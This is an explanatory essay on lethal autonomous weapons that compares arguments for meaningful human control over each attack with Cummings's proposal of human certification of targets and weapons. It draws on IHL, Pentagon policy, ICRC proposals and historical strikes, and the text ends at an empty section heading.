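# Human control or human certification of lethal autonomous weapons

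## Autonomous weapons and the points at which people decide

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. To engage a target is to use force against it, and an engagement is one use of force against a single target or a group struck together. Such weapons have existed for decades. Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) found that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire on incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. Offensive examples are rarer. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes two: Israel's Harpy, a drone that has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Russia's V2U, which reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets without an operator.

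This definition stays close to the one that the US military has used since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it depends on what the operator still has to do and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. A sophisticated weapon that waits for a person's order is therefore not autonomous, though a crude weapon can be. The US definition also includes weapons that operators can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so the missile defences count too.

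States have negotiated over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts the text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still includes a weapon in the category when a person has set the parameters of its target, which matters a good deal for the argument over human control. If a commander tells a drone to look for one type of tank in one valley, and the drone finds such a tank and hits it, the drone is an autonomous weapon even though a person described the target beforehand. The GGE settled on a reworded characterization in September 2026, though the lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks it leaves key questions open.

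Campaigners have sometimes defined autonomous weapons differently. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines "fully autonomous weapons" as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Because the objection is part of this definition, it rules out asking whether people might control an autonomous weapon well enough. The functional definition leaves that question open, which makes it more useful for comparing the two sides.

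### Automation and autonomy

Engineers use "autonomous" in another sense, and the two are easy to confuse. M.L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, explains the engineering sense in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). An automated system follows clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous data. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when the room falls below a set temperature. An autonomous system interprets data about an unstructured world, generates options and picks one under uncertainty. A driverless car has to do this whenever something unfamiliar appears in the road. Many machines are somewhere in between. Cummings's example is the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone that is highly automated and uses a low level of autonomy only when it loses its link to its operators and has to land itself at an emergency airfield.

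The engineering sense of autonomy concerns how a machine reasons, whereas the military definition concerns what the operator leaves to it, so the same weapon can get different labels. Cummings classes the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences as mainly automated, yet a defence that picks out and fires on incoming rockets by itself meets the Pentagon's definition of autonomy. Cummings counts the Tomahawk cruise missile among the autonomous offensive weapons already in service, because it can fly more than 1,000 miles and match the terrain against stored images to find a building. But the Pentagon classes weapons that engage only the targets or specific target groups an operator has selected as "semi-autonomous", and a Tomahawk sent to a chosen building seems to belong in that class. Citing the Tomahawk as proof that autonomous weapons work therefore overlooks the fact that people had already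 picked its target.

### The rules that an attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules come up often in this debate.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. *Precautions in attack* requires them to take practicable steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target or calling off a strike when the facts change.

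These duties bind states, the parties to a conflict and individual people. They do not bind machines, as the experts of the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed. Analysts can do some of the work weeks before an attack, such as establishing that a building is an ammunition depot. Proportionality is harder to settle in advance because it depends partly on who is near the depot when the weapon arrives.

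### One strike, from design to impact

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, shows who would decide what in a strike by a drone like the Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the details that follow are from the 2023 text.

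People first decide whether to develop the weapon. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development begins. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks. Engineers then decide which tasks to give to people and which to the machine, a choice they call role allocation. They also decide what the drone's sensor will treat as a radar, so they make some of the judgements about targets during design, years before any war.

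The Pentagon then requires tests of the hardware and software, followed by trials in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Discovering in testing that the drone mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one does less harm than discovering it in combat.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the Protocol to conduct a *weapons review*, a legal check of a new weapon before use. The reviewers determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. They might clear the radar hunter for the open sea but not for cities. They cannot approve a particular strike, because they do not know where or when anyone will launch one.

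Senior officials must approve the weapon a second time before the military fields it. Commanders write doctrine for it and train the crews. If its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment later change enough, senior officials must review it again.

People also decide on the target. Cummings describes a process that takes days or weeks for a planned strike on a fixed target. A team picks the target, a senior official authorises it after consulting lawyers, and the pilot who drops the bomb does neither. The depot is a *static target*, one that is fixed, mapped and chosen in advance. A mobile radar is a *dynamic target*, which moves or appears during the operation, and a commander may not know where it is. With the radar hunter, the commander can approve only a description and a set of limits, for example military radars of a given type, inside a given box on the map, for the next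 two hours, with no more than three engagements. The GGE's draft also lists limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.

An operator then activates the drone. Until then, someone can hold the launch. Afterwards the drone matches a signal to the description and attacks, and whether a person can still intervene depends on how the engineers built it. The Pentagon requires clear procedures for switching functions off. It also requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to break off or get further input from an operator. Some guided weapons send back pictures until impact, so the crew has a short time to move the aim point or steer the weapon away. With others, nobody can intervene after launch. Weapons without autonomy can have the same limit, and Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a thrown rock.

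People make decisions at many points, but about different things. Officials and reviewers judge a type of weapon, and the commander judges a type of target within limits. With the radar-hunting weapon, no one has judged the particular radar it attacks or what is next to it.

In other kinds of strike, people decide at different points. The crew of a remotely piloted Predator guides the drone to the target, identifies it and approves the launch, so human judgement comes near the end of the process. A fighter pilot who meets a sudden threat may have seconds to decide alone, using only information from sensors and computers. When a squad storms a building, one commander has set the rules of engagement, another has authorised the raid, and each soldier decides whether to shoot. Horowitz and Scharre count all of these as real decisions, and their examples make it hard to name one point at which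 people have always exercised control.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify weapons by the human's place in a "loop", the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, gives the usual meanings. With a human *in* the loop, the process needs a person to go ahead. With a human *on* the loop, the machine carries out most of the process while a person watches and can interrupt. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine completes the process by itself.

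The labels often describe how people use a weapon rather than a fixed property of the machine. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Just Security reasonably concludes that autonomy depends on how people choose to use a weapon as well as on what its hardware can do.

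The label also depends on which decisions the loop covers. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, reported a disagreement about the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon that flies to a group of enemy ships and picks one to hit. One colleague of the blogger called it autonomous because it selects a target. Another disagreed because a person had selected the targets before launch. The blogger thought both were right. A person is in the loop if it starts with the approval of the group of ships, but not if it covers only the choice of one ship at the end of the flight.

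The Pentagon's phrase "specific target group" has the same problem. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent after a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the lone tanks that the drones now find are still the target that the commander approved.

### The phrase "meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced different terms into the debate. In March 2013 the British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry considered this legal, provided that the system could be shown to assess IHL principles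 properly.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, set these two statements side by side and asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group specified "meaningful" because someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" could cover almost anything. It wanted informed operators, a positive human action to start each attack, and people who would answer for the outcome. Two months later, a minister assured the House of Commons that a person always sets the parameters when a defensive system runs in automatic mode (Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013), which was the kind of assurance the group had called insufficient. Article 36 (2015) told members of Parliament that control must amount to more than people pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

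The phrase "meaningful human control" reached the CCW quickly. Article 36 circulated a memorandum before the treaty's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. Duck of Minerva reported that the states there agreed not to deploy any weapon that lacked meaningful human control. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is more cautious. It says that many states welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work. UNIDIR's account is easier to believe, because states went on arguing about the term for so long. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) records that the United States still objected years later that a focus on "control" would obscure the real difficulties. American policy refers to "appropriate levels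 of human judgment" instead.

Even so, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the phrase with shifting the debate from where automation ends and autonomy begins to how much control people should keep. They think negotiators have a better chance with the second question.

But as the phrase spread, others soon dropped Article 36's specification that the control be over *individual attacks*. UNIDIR noticed the omission at once and asked what people were supposed to control. Some thought they should control each decision to attack a given target. Others thought people could exercise enough control by designing a weapon to work reliably and predictably, without anyone approving each shot. Cummings later took this second view further and proposed "meaningful human certification" in place of control.

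The two sides disagree about whether a person must control each engagement or whether people may certify the target and the weapon beforehand. In the case of the radar-hunting drone, one side wants a person to judge the strike on the particular radar, in its surroundings, before the drone dives. The other would accept the strike if a commander had approved that type of target and the conditions for attacking it, and if tests had shown that the drone identifies such targets better than people do.

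## The case for human control over each attack

The argument for human control over each attack starts from the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, puts duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting international humanitarian law, builds on this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that decision. Machines can do technical work, but a person must judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough for the particular attack and place.

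That judgement goes out of date. Suppose a commander activates the radar-hunting drone at noon, when the only matching radar stands in an empty field. At one o'clock the radar's crew parks it beside a hospital, the kind of move Amoroso and Tamburrini warn about. The radar is still the same type of target inside the same box on the map, and the drone's sensor picks up the same signal. But a strike would now do far more harm to civilians, so an attack that was proportionate at noon may be unlawful at one. People's legal status can change even faster. A soldier gains protection the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian who had joined the fighting regains it when he stops.

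Much depends on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not make clear whether a drone that strikes three radars in an afternoon makes one attack or three. If the whole patrol counted as one attack, one approval would cover it. The ICRC says that each selection and engagement of a target is a separate attack, and that each begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can make the legal assessment after that. The commander must therefore judge, at activation, every strike the weapon might make across its area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody could do this for a weapon operating without restrictions in a city. The ICRC concludes that commanders may use autonomous weapons only under limits tight enough to leave few possible outcomes.

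Roff and Moyes (2016) are stricter in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Heather Roff is a researcher on politics and security, and Richard Moyes is managing partner of Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". They infer from Article 57 that people must exercise judgement over each attack at the tactical level, so a general's approval of a campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not go on to another attack unless a person orders it to. They worry that as weapons cover more ground, militaries will describe larger and larger operations as one "attack", and commanders will approve more while knowing less about it. But they concede that the law does not fix the boundaries of an attack. One attack can already involve several uses of force against several objects, and how close together these must be is an open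 question.

These two readings differ more than their shared slogan suggests. The ICRC lets the commander make the judgement before launch, provided that he or she can think through everything that might happen. This is a form of advance approval, though much narrower than approving a type of target wherever it appears. Article 57 mentions people who plan attacks as well as people who decide on them, so it does not clearly require anyone to look at the target just before impact. The legal argument shows that somebody must have considered the circumstances of each strike, but it is weaker support for requiring a person at the controls in the final minute.

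The better argument for human control over each attack is that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. Supporters of certification can argue that a weapon with a lower error rate than people would spare more civilians overall. Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, grant for the sake of argument that weapons may come to do better than soldiers on average. They deny that this would hold in every situation, because machines go wrong in different ways. In adversarial tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily spot. If people and machines have different weaknesses, taking the person out removes a check, and it is doubtful that an attacker who does so has taken all feasible precautions. The argument assumes that operators catch such mistakes under combat conditions.

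### What "meaningful" requires

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon each time. There is wide agreement that this is not control, even though a human fires the weapon. It is harder to say what the person would need in order to have control.

Roff and Moyes set out four conditions:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
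- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Identifiable people are accountable to a certain standard.

Predictability here depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. The same munition is more predictable over open water than over a town, and more predictable for ten minutes than for a day. Under the third condition, Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene instead of a person for systems that work faster than people can. They leave open how much of each quality is enough, because they regard that as a political choice for states.

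Horowitz and Scharre instead ask how people control the weapons they already have. They object to a definition of meaningful control proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of military robots. It required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. They point out that, by that standard, soldiers have lacked meaningful control since at least the invention of the catapult.

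Their own account has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that their control is effective. Even the fighter pilot who relies only on sensors can meet all three by understanding how the missile behaves and judging whether this shot is right.

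The third component covers much of what Cummings wants from certification, including testing. The dispute with Cummings is then whether good test results can make up for an operator who knows little about the particular attack.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow an idea from the philosophy of free will, that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this idea to machines that act on people's behalf and derive two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

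*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour must change when the morally relevant facts and reasons change. If there are children at the target, the system must detect them and the attack must stop, but it must not report children when there are none. A system can give the right answers without tracking the relevant facts. One well-known image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon could likewise pass its trials by relying on some feature of the test range that happens to coincide with enemy vehicles.

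*Tracing* requires that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. The usual example is a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but had chosen to drink knowing they would drive home. For machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system would allow the right manoeuvre, but did not, may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent. If the pilot did check, but the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility goes back to the designers.

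This theory does not fully support either side. Under it, having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control, but it is not required either, because the reasons that the system tracks may be those of designers or policymakers. In principle, a weapon could therefore be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it. The theory is still demanding, because a high test score does not prove that a weapon tracks the relevant reasons. Testers would also have to find out which features the weapon relies on and whether it would still respond correctly in untested conditions.

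Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three roles for the human. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive harm. As an *accountability attractor*, the person has enough control for a court to hold someone criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives. These roles make responsibility and dignity part of the definition of control.

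They doubt that one standard can secure all three roles for every weapon, so they adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned strikes on known targets, or places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
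| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person supervises and can abort | Defence against objects only, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless time and area are so narrow that the choice of target is really the operator's |

Levels 3 and 4 would be lawful only where states had agreed on an exception. Each exception would depend on the weapon's task, surroundings and abilities. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are reasons for stricter control because they make a weapon harder to predict.

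### A loitering munition on patrol

The scale is specific enough to apply to an example. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli anti-radar weapon, can circle over an area for up to nine hours. Suppose a commander sends one to patrol a coast that includes a fishing port, programmed to attack any radar that fits its target profile.

Without further human involvement, this is level 5, which does not give humans control over each attack. If the enemy moves a radar next to a school in the sixth hour, nobody can call off the strike. The commander could plausibly tell a court that the change was unforeseeable, and no person has made a decision about whoever is standing beside the radar.

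Adding a data link and an abort button raises the patrol to level 4. It still fails, because Amoroso and Tamburrini accept supervision alone only for defences against things like shells and missiles. They expect that as weapons get faster, supervisors will watch decisions without having time to question them.

Next, suppose the operator must approve each dive. Over the fishing port, this is probably still too little control, because civilians are present and no one planned the target in advance. The default therefore applies, so the munition would report the radars it had found and the operator would choose which, if any, to attack. Far out at sea, with no civilian ships nearby, approving each dive could be enough, although the long loitering time counts against it. An operator who sees only a flashing box marked "radar" can judge an attack little better than the person with the light bulb.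 Amoroso and Tamburrini want the operator to see what the machine has detected and why it proposes to attack, and they want training to cover its known weaknesses.

Some attacks might be acceptable with nobody involved after launch. If a commander fires a salvo at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the targets as the commander's choice. By the same reasoning, a munition that has a few minutes to hit one radar at a known site would seem acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept the British Brimstone missile when it searches a "kill box" for its own targets, though they call this a borderline case. An early Brimstone could work only in that mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. Civilians were often close by in that war, and the Royal Air Force paid to have the missile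 modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser.

### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC wants a treaty, but it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. In an advocacy paper from June, the ICRC (2026) treats their use as a settled fact and asks how states should regulate it. Its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), still calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Six days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

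One of the treaty's two bans would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC has in mind systems that keep learning after activation, and swarms whose members produce behaviour that nobody designed. It compares using a weapon the user cannot understand to "blind firing".

The other ban covers weapons that target people. Soldiers can surrender or fall wounded in countless ways, and a target profile fixed in advance cannot allow for them all. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of them. Its proposed wording would prohibit any weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person,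 or whose target profile represents people. A weapon that targets tanks seems to fall outside this wording, even though a tank has a crew.

Militaries could use any other autonomous weapon only against things that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, warships, tanks and military radars. The working paper illustrates the reason with a civilian bus. An army might use the bus to carry troops, which makes it a lawful target for a while, and then return it to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to become a civilian object in the meantime. There would also be limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, and militaries could use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Someone would have to supervise it effectively and be able to intervene in time and switch it off.

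These rules would not allow the patrol over the fishing port, because civilians are there. The patrol far out at sea could go ahead under supervision, without a human approving each dive, if it were short enough and covered a small enough area. Here the ICRC is more permissive than Amoroso and Tamburrini, because it would permit any autonomy that stays within its bans and limits, whereas they would forbid any that states had not specifically agreed to. They noticed this difference when they compared their scheme with an earlier version of the ICRC's.

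One advantage of the ICRC's limits is that they resemble what most militaries already do. The ICRC says militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against objects like missiles and radars, in places without civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can step in. Landmines are the main exception. But armed forces are now investing in loitering munitions, swarms and AI for use against more kinds of targets in more kinds of places. The limits would therefore restrict militaries little today but much more later, which is presumably why the ICRC wants the limits adopted soon.

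The draft that the GGE was discussing in August 2026 had no ban on weapons that target people, and it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for both measures but supported the rest of the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants a binding treaty. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the GGE in March, calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. The coalition argues that without such control there can be no meaningful accountability.

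### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics have long complained that "meaningful human control" could mean almost anything. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all support it. One wants a human in the loop, another accepts a human on the loop, and the third requires no human control beyond the original programming. All three could sign the same treaty without changing what they do. Neslage (2015), in *Does "Meaningful Human Control" Have Potential for the Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems?*, concludes that the phrase is appealing for its simplicity but too vague to apply successfully. Neslage also records that Pakistan rejected the phrase as too vague because it wanted a clear and complete ban, so the complaint does not come only from states that want to avoid restrictions.

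A more detailed definition can still leave key terms open to dispute. Crootof points out that if states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's definition, they would then argue over what counts as "sufficient" information or "proper" training. The legal scholar Masoud Zamani, writing for the Lieber Institute, finds the same problem in a list that the UN Secretary-General compiled in 2024 from states' submissions. According to the list, people must keep the ability to limit targets, area and duration, to change the mission and to switch the weapon off. They must also be able to exercise judgement "to the extent required by" IHL, but how much IHL requires is itself in dispute. Zamani thinks the phrase works better as a guide for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test for commanders in battle.

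The usual reply is that much of the law relies on vague terms. Courts have applied the word "reasonable" for centuries without an exact definition, and its meaning has built up case by case. Crootof gives two examples from the law of weapons, which forbids arms that are "by nature indiscriminate" and arms that cause "unnecessary suffering". Both standards settle the extreme cases but leave room for honest disagreement about the ones in between, and the conduct of states gradually makes the standards more precise. Vague wording also makes it easier for states to agree on a principle, and it can adapt to weapons not yet invented.

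Roff and Moyes add that existing law is no more precise, though opponents of a new rule often say autonomous weapons need only comply with it. Existing law regulates "attacks", a term with no fixed boundaries, and new weapons may well stretch its meaning. In their view, the word "meaningful" indicates that states still have to decide what kind of control they want.

This is a fair defence of the phrase as a starting point, but it is less convincing as a prediction that practice will settle its meaning, as one of Crootof's own examples suggests. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. Practice did not resolve that disagreement. Many states eventually settled the question for themselves by joining a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines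 outright, but the United States did not join. Courts also regularly hear disputes about what is reasonable, whereas few outsiders will ever learn how a military controlled a particular strike. The vagueness objection is therefore a good reason to prefer rules like the ICRC's, which specify kinds of target and place, over a treaty that contains only the phrase.

Crootof defends the phrase "meaningful human control" but would reject outright any definition that prioritized control even when it increased the risk to soldiers and civilians. For example, a commander may have to choose between a precision-guided missile and a piloted bomber. The pilot may have more control over the attack, but the missile may be more accurate and so kill fewer bystanders.

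## The case for certifying targets and weapons in advance

Cummings would choose the more accurate missile over the piloted bomber in Crootof's example, at least for a strike on a mapped building. In her 2019 essay in Technology and Society, she argues that pilots control an attack far less than the phrase "meaningful human control" suggests. When she flew F/A-18s for the US Navy, part of her job was to carry a radar-guided missile towards an enemy aircraft, give it an initial estimate of the target's position, and turn away once the missile's own radar had locked on. She thinks drone crews do much the same work today, but from a safe distance.

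She also finds the phrase too vague to guide anyone. It could mean that a person must launch the weapon, but that person may be thousands of miles from the target. It could also mean that a person must watch the weapon until impact and be ready to abort, but people under pressure often do this badly. She prefers to allocate roles by asking whether a person or a machine does each task better.

### Dividing work between people and machines

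Engineers have argued about which tasks to give people and which to give machines since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and a US National Research Council committee compared the two ahead of a new national air traffic control system. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints their list. The committee judged machines to be faster, stronger and more consistent, and better at deduction and at handling several streams of information at once. It judged people to be better at recognising patterns, coping with variation, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and correcting errors.

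In *Automation as alien*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan calls Fitts's list well out of date, because sensors and computers now beat people at many of the things Fitts thought people did better. Critics also complained that the list encouraged engineers to replace the person wherever the machine scored higher. According to Cummings, many engineers were already inclined to do so, since they saw the human operator as a disturbance that they should design out of the system.

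Sheridan and his colleagues developed a scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Level 5 roughly matches a human "in" the loop, and level 6 a human "on" the loop. The scale describes who has authority but does not help much in deciding who should have it. An engineer may know that a missile defence runs at level 6 without knowing whether the operator's veto makes it safer.

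To help with that decision, Cummings built on three kinds of behaviour that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen had described in 1983, based on skills, rules and knowledge. She added a fourth, expertise, and also added uncertainty, which rises from each kind to the next.

| Behaviour | Example from flying | Who should do it, according to Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: practised, almost automatic responses | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | A machine, if its sensors are reliable |
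| Rule: following a stored procedure | Finding and following the right checklist when a warning light comes on | Possibly a machine, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge: judging what to do when no rule quite fits | Deciding in 2009 to land a US Airways jet on the Hudson River after both engines failed | Mostly people, with machines to organise and filter the data |
| Expertise: fast judgement built on experience of very different conditions | Handling a new emergency after many earlier system failures | People, with machines as teammates |

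Cummings uses "uncertainty" to mean that nobody can determine the situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded. It can come from the weather, the enemy, a failing sensor, a tired operator or the algorithm itself. Machines have a clear advantage when uncertainty is low, because people need about half a second to react to what they see and struggle to concentrate on a steady task for more than 20 to 30 minutes. As uncertainty rises, the advantage shifts to people, because an algorithm can weigh only the variables its designers thought to include.

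This claim concerns relative strengths, and people may still do badly at the top of the scale. In 2009, iced sensors gave the pilots of Air France Flight 447 false information, they could not cope with it, and the aircraft crashed. The scheme also does not always assign a whole task to either people or machines. In the Hudson landing, the captain chose the river while the aircraft's computers trimmed the plane and worked out the best gliding speed. In 2014, Cummings recommended this kind of collaboration for most difficult work. In one experiment she cites, a highly automated team of search robots did up to 50 per cent better when an operator coached it.

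Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, applied the scheme to weapons. She thought an autonomous drone could very probably hit a static target on a military base, as many countries' missiles already did. But she did not think a drone hunting one individual could confirm from live images that it had found the right person and that its weapon would kill nobody else.

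### Belgrade and northern Iraq

Much of the 2019 argument rests on two real attacks. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with Joint Direct Attack Munitions, which are GPS-guided bombs. The attack killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the mistake.

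The other attack took place on 14 April 1994, while American fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel across the zone. A controller aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other planes, had given them permission to enter, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15 fighters on patrol did not know this. The F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the attack.

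In Cummings's terms, the Black Hawks were a dynamic target in a situation of high uncertainty. The pilots had little time to identify moving aircraft that might be a threat. People in that position tend not to weigh all the relevant information, and Cummings says similar mistakes remain common. The pilots killed 26 people on their own side even though they had about as much control over the attack as a person could have.

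It is less certain that a better weapon would have saved the people aboard the Black Hawks. A machine that could reliably tell a Black Hawk from a Hind might not have fired. But it would have relied on the same controllers for news of friendly flights, and they would have failed to provide it then too. The case is good evidence that human control can fail, but weaker evidence about what would have prevented the deaths.

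The embassy was a static target, so Cummings thinks the attack should have involved little uncertainty. In such an attack, other people have already chosen and authorised the target, and the pilot's main job is to bring the weapon to its release point. The pilot may call off the attack, for example on seeing civilians in the area, but is also flying the aircraft and watching for anti-aircraft missiles. Cummings therefore doubts that the pilot adds much control, and thinks people exercise control best when they approve the target.

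### Two layers of certification

Her proposal, "meaningful human certification", has two layers. *Strategic certification* requires a senior decision maker to approve a target and the conditions for attacking it. The decision must comply with the laws of war, including distinction and proportionality. *Design certification* requires tests showing that the weapon identifies and engages approved targets better than people would.

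Suppose the target is a warehouse full of ammunition and the weapon is a Tomahawk cruise missile. At the strategic layer, analysts and weapons specialists identify the building, determine its position and compare ways to attack it. A senior official then approves the target, perhaps on condition that the strike takes place at night, after the workers have gone home.

Certification at the design layer compares the Tomahawk with a pilot sent on the same mission. The missile can deliver a similar payload to within metres of its target, and its image matching is a highly reliable form of computer vision that uses no machine learning. The pilot gets tired and may be shot down. The missile costs about $1 million and planning the strike takes a lot of labour, but Cummings has no doubt that the missile outperforms the pilot, so the strike passes both layers.

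Suppose the commander wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers somewhere along 20 miles of road. As with the radar-hunting drone, an official can approve only a description and some conditions: launchers of this type, on this road, tonight, and no attack if civilian vehicles are close by. The weapon itself would have to tell a launcher from a lorry in the dark, perhaps with a tarpaulin over half the vehicle, and break off the attack if a bus pulled up behind.

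In 2019, Cummings did not believe a weapon could do this reliably. The US military had spent heavily for more than 20 years on automatically recognizing moving and unmapped targets, and newer systems based on machine learning still produced many false alarms. She also pointed to a simulation in which a deep-learning system had trouble with a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they were in unusual positions. A bus lying on its side is rare on an ordinary road but much less so on a battlefield. The search for launchers therefore fails design certification, and a person has to identify each vehicle before an attack.

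The strategic layer also contributes much less in the launcher example. Officials can assess the warehouse and its surroundings, but they approve the launchers only as a category, so the weapon has to apply distinction, and some of proportionality, to whatever it finds. Design certification would then have to cover legal judgements as well as accuracy. Just Security warns that if legal advisers are absent when engineers write the code, technical choices will determine how the weapon complies with the law.

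### The standard a weapon would have to meet

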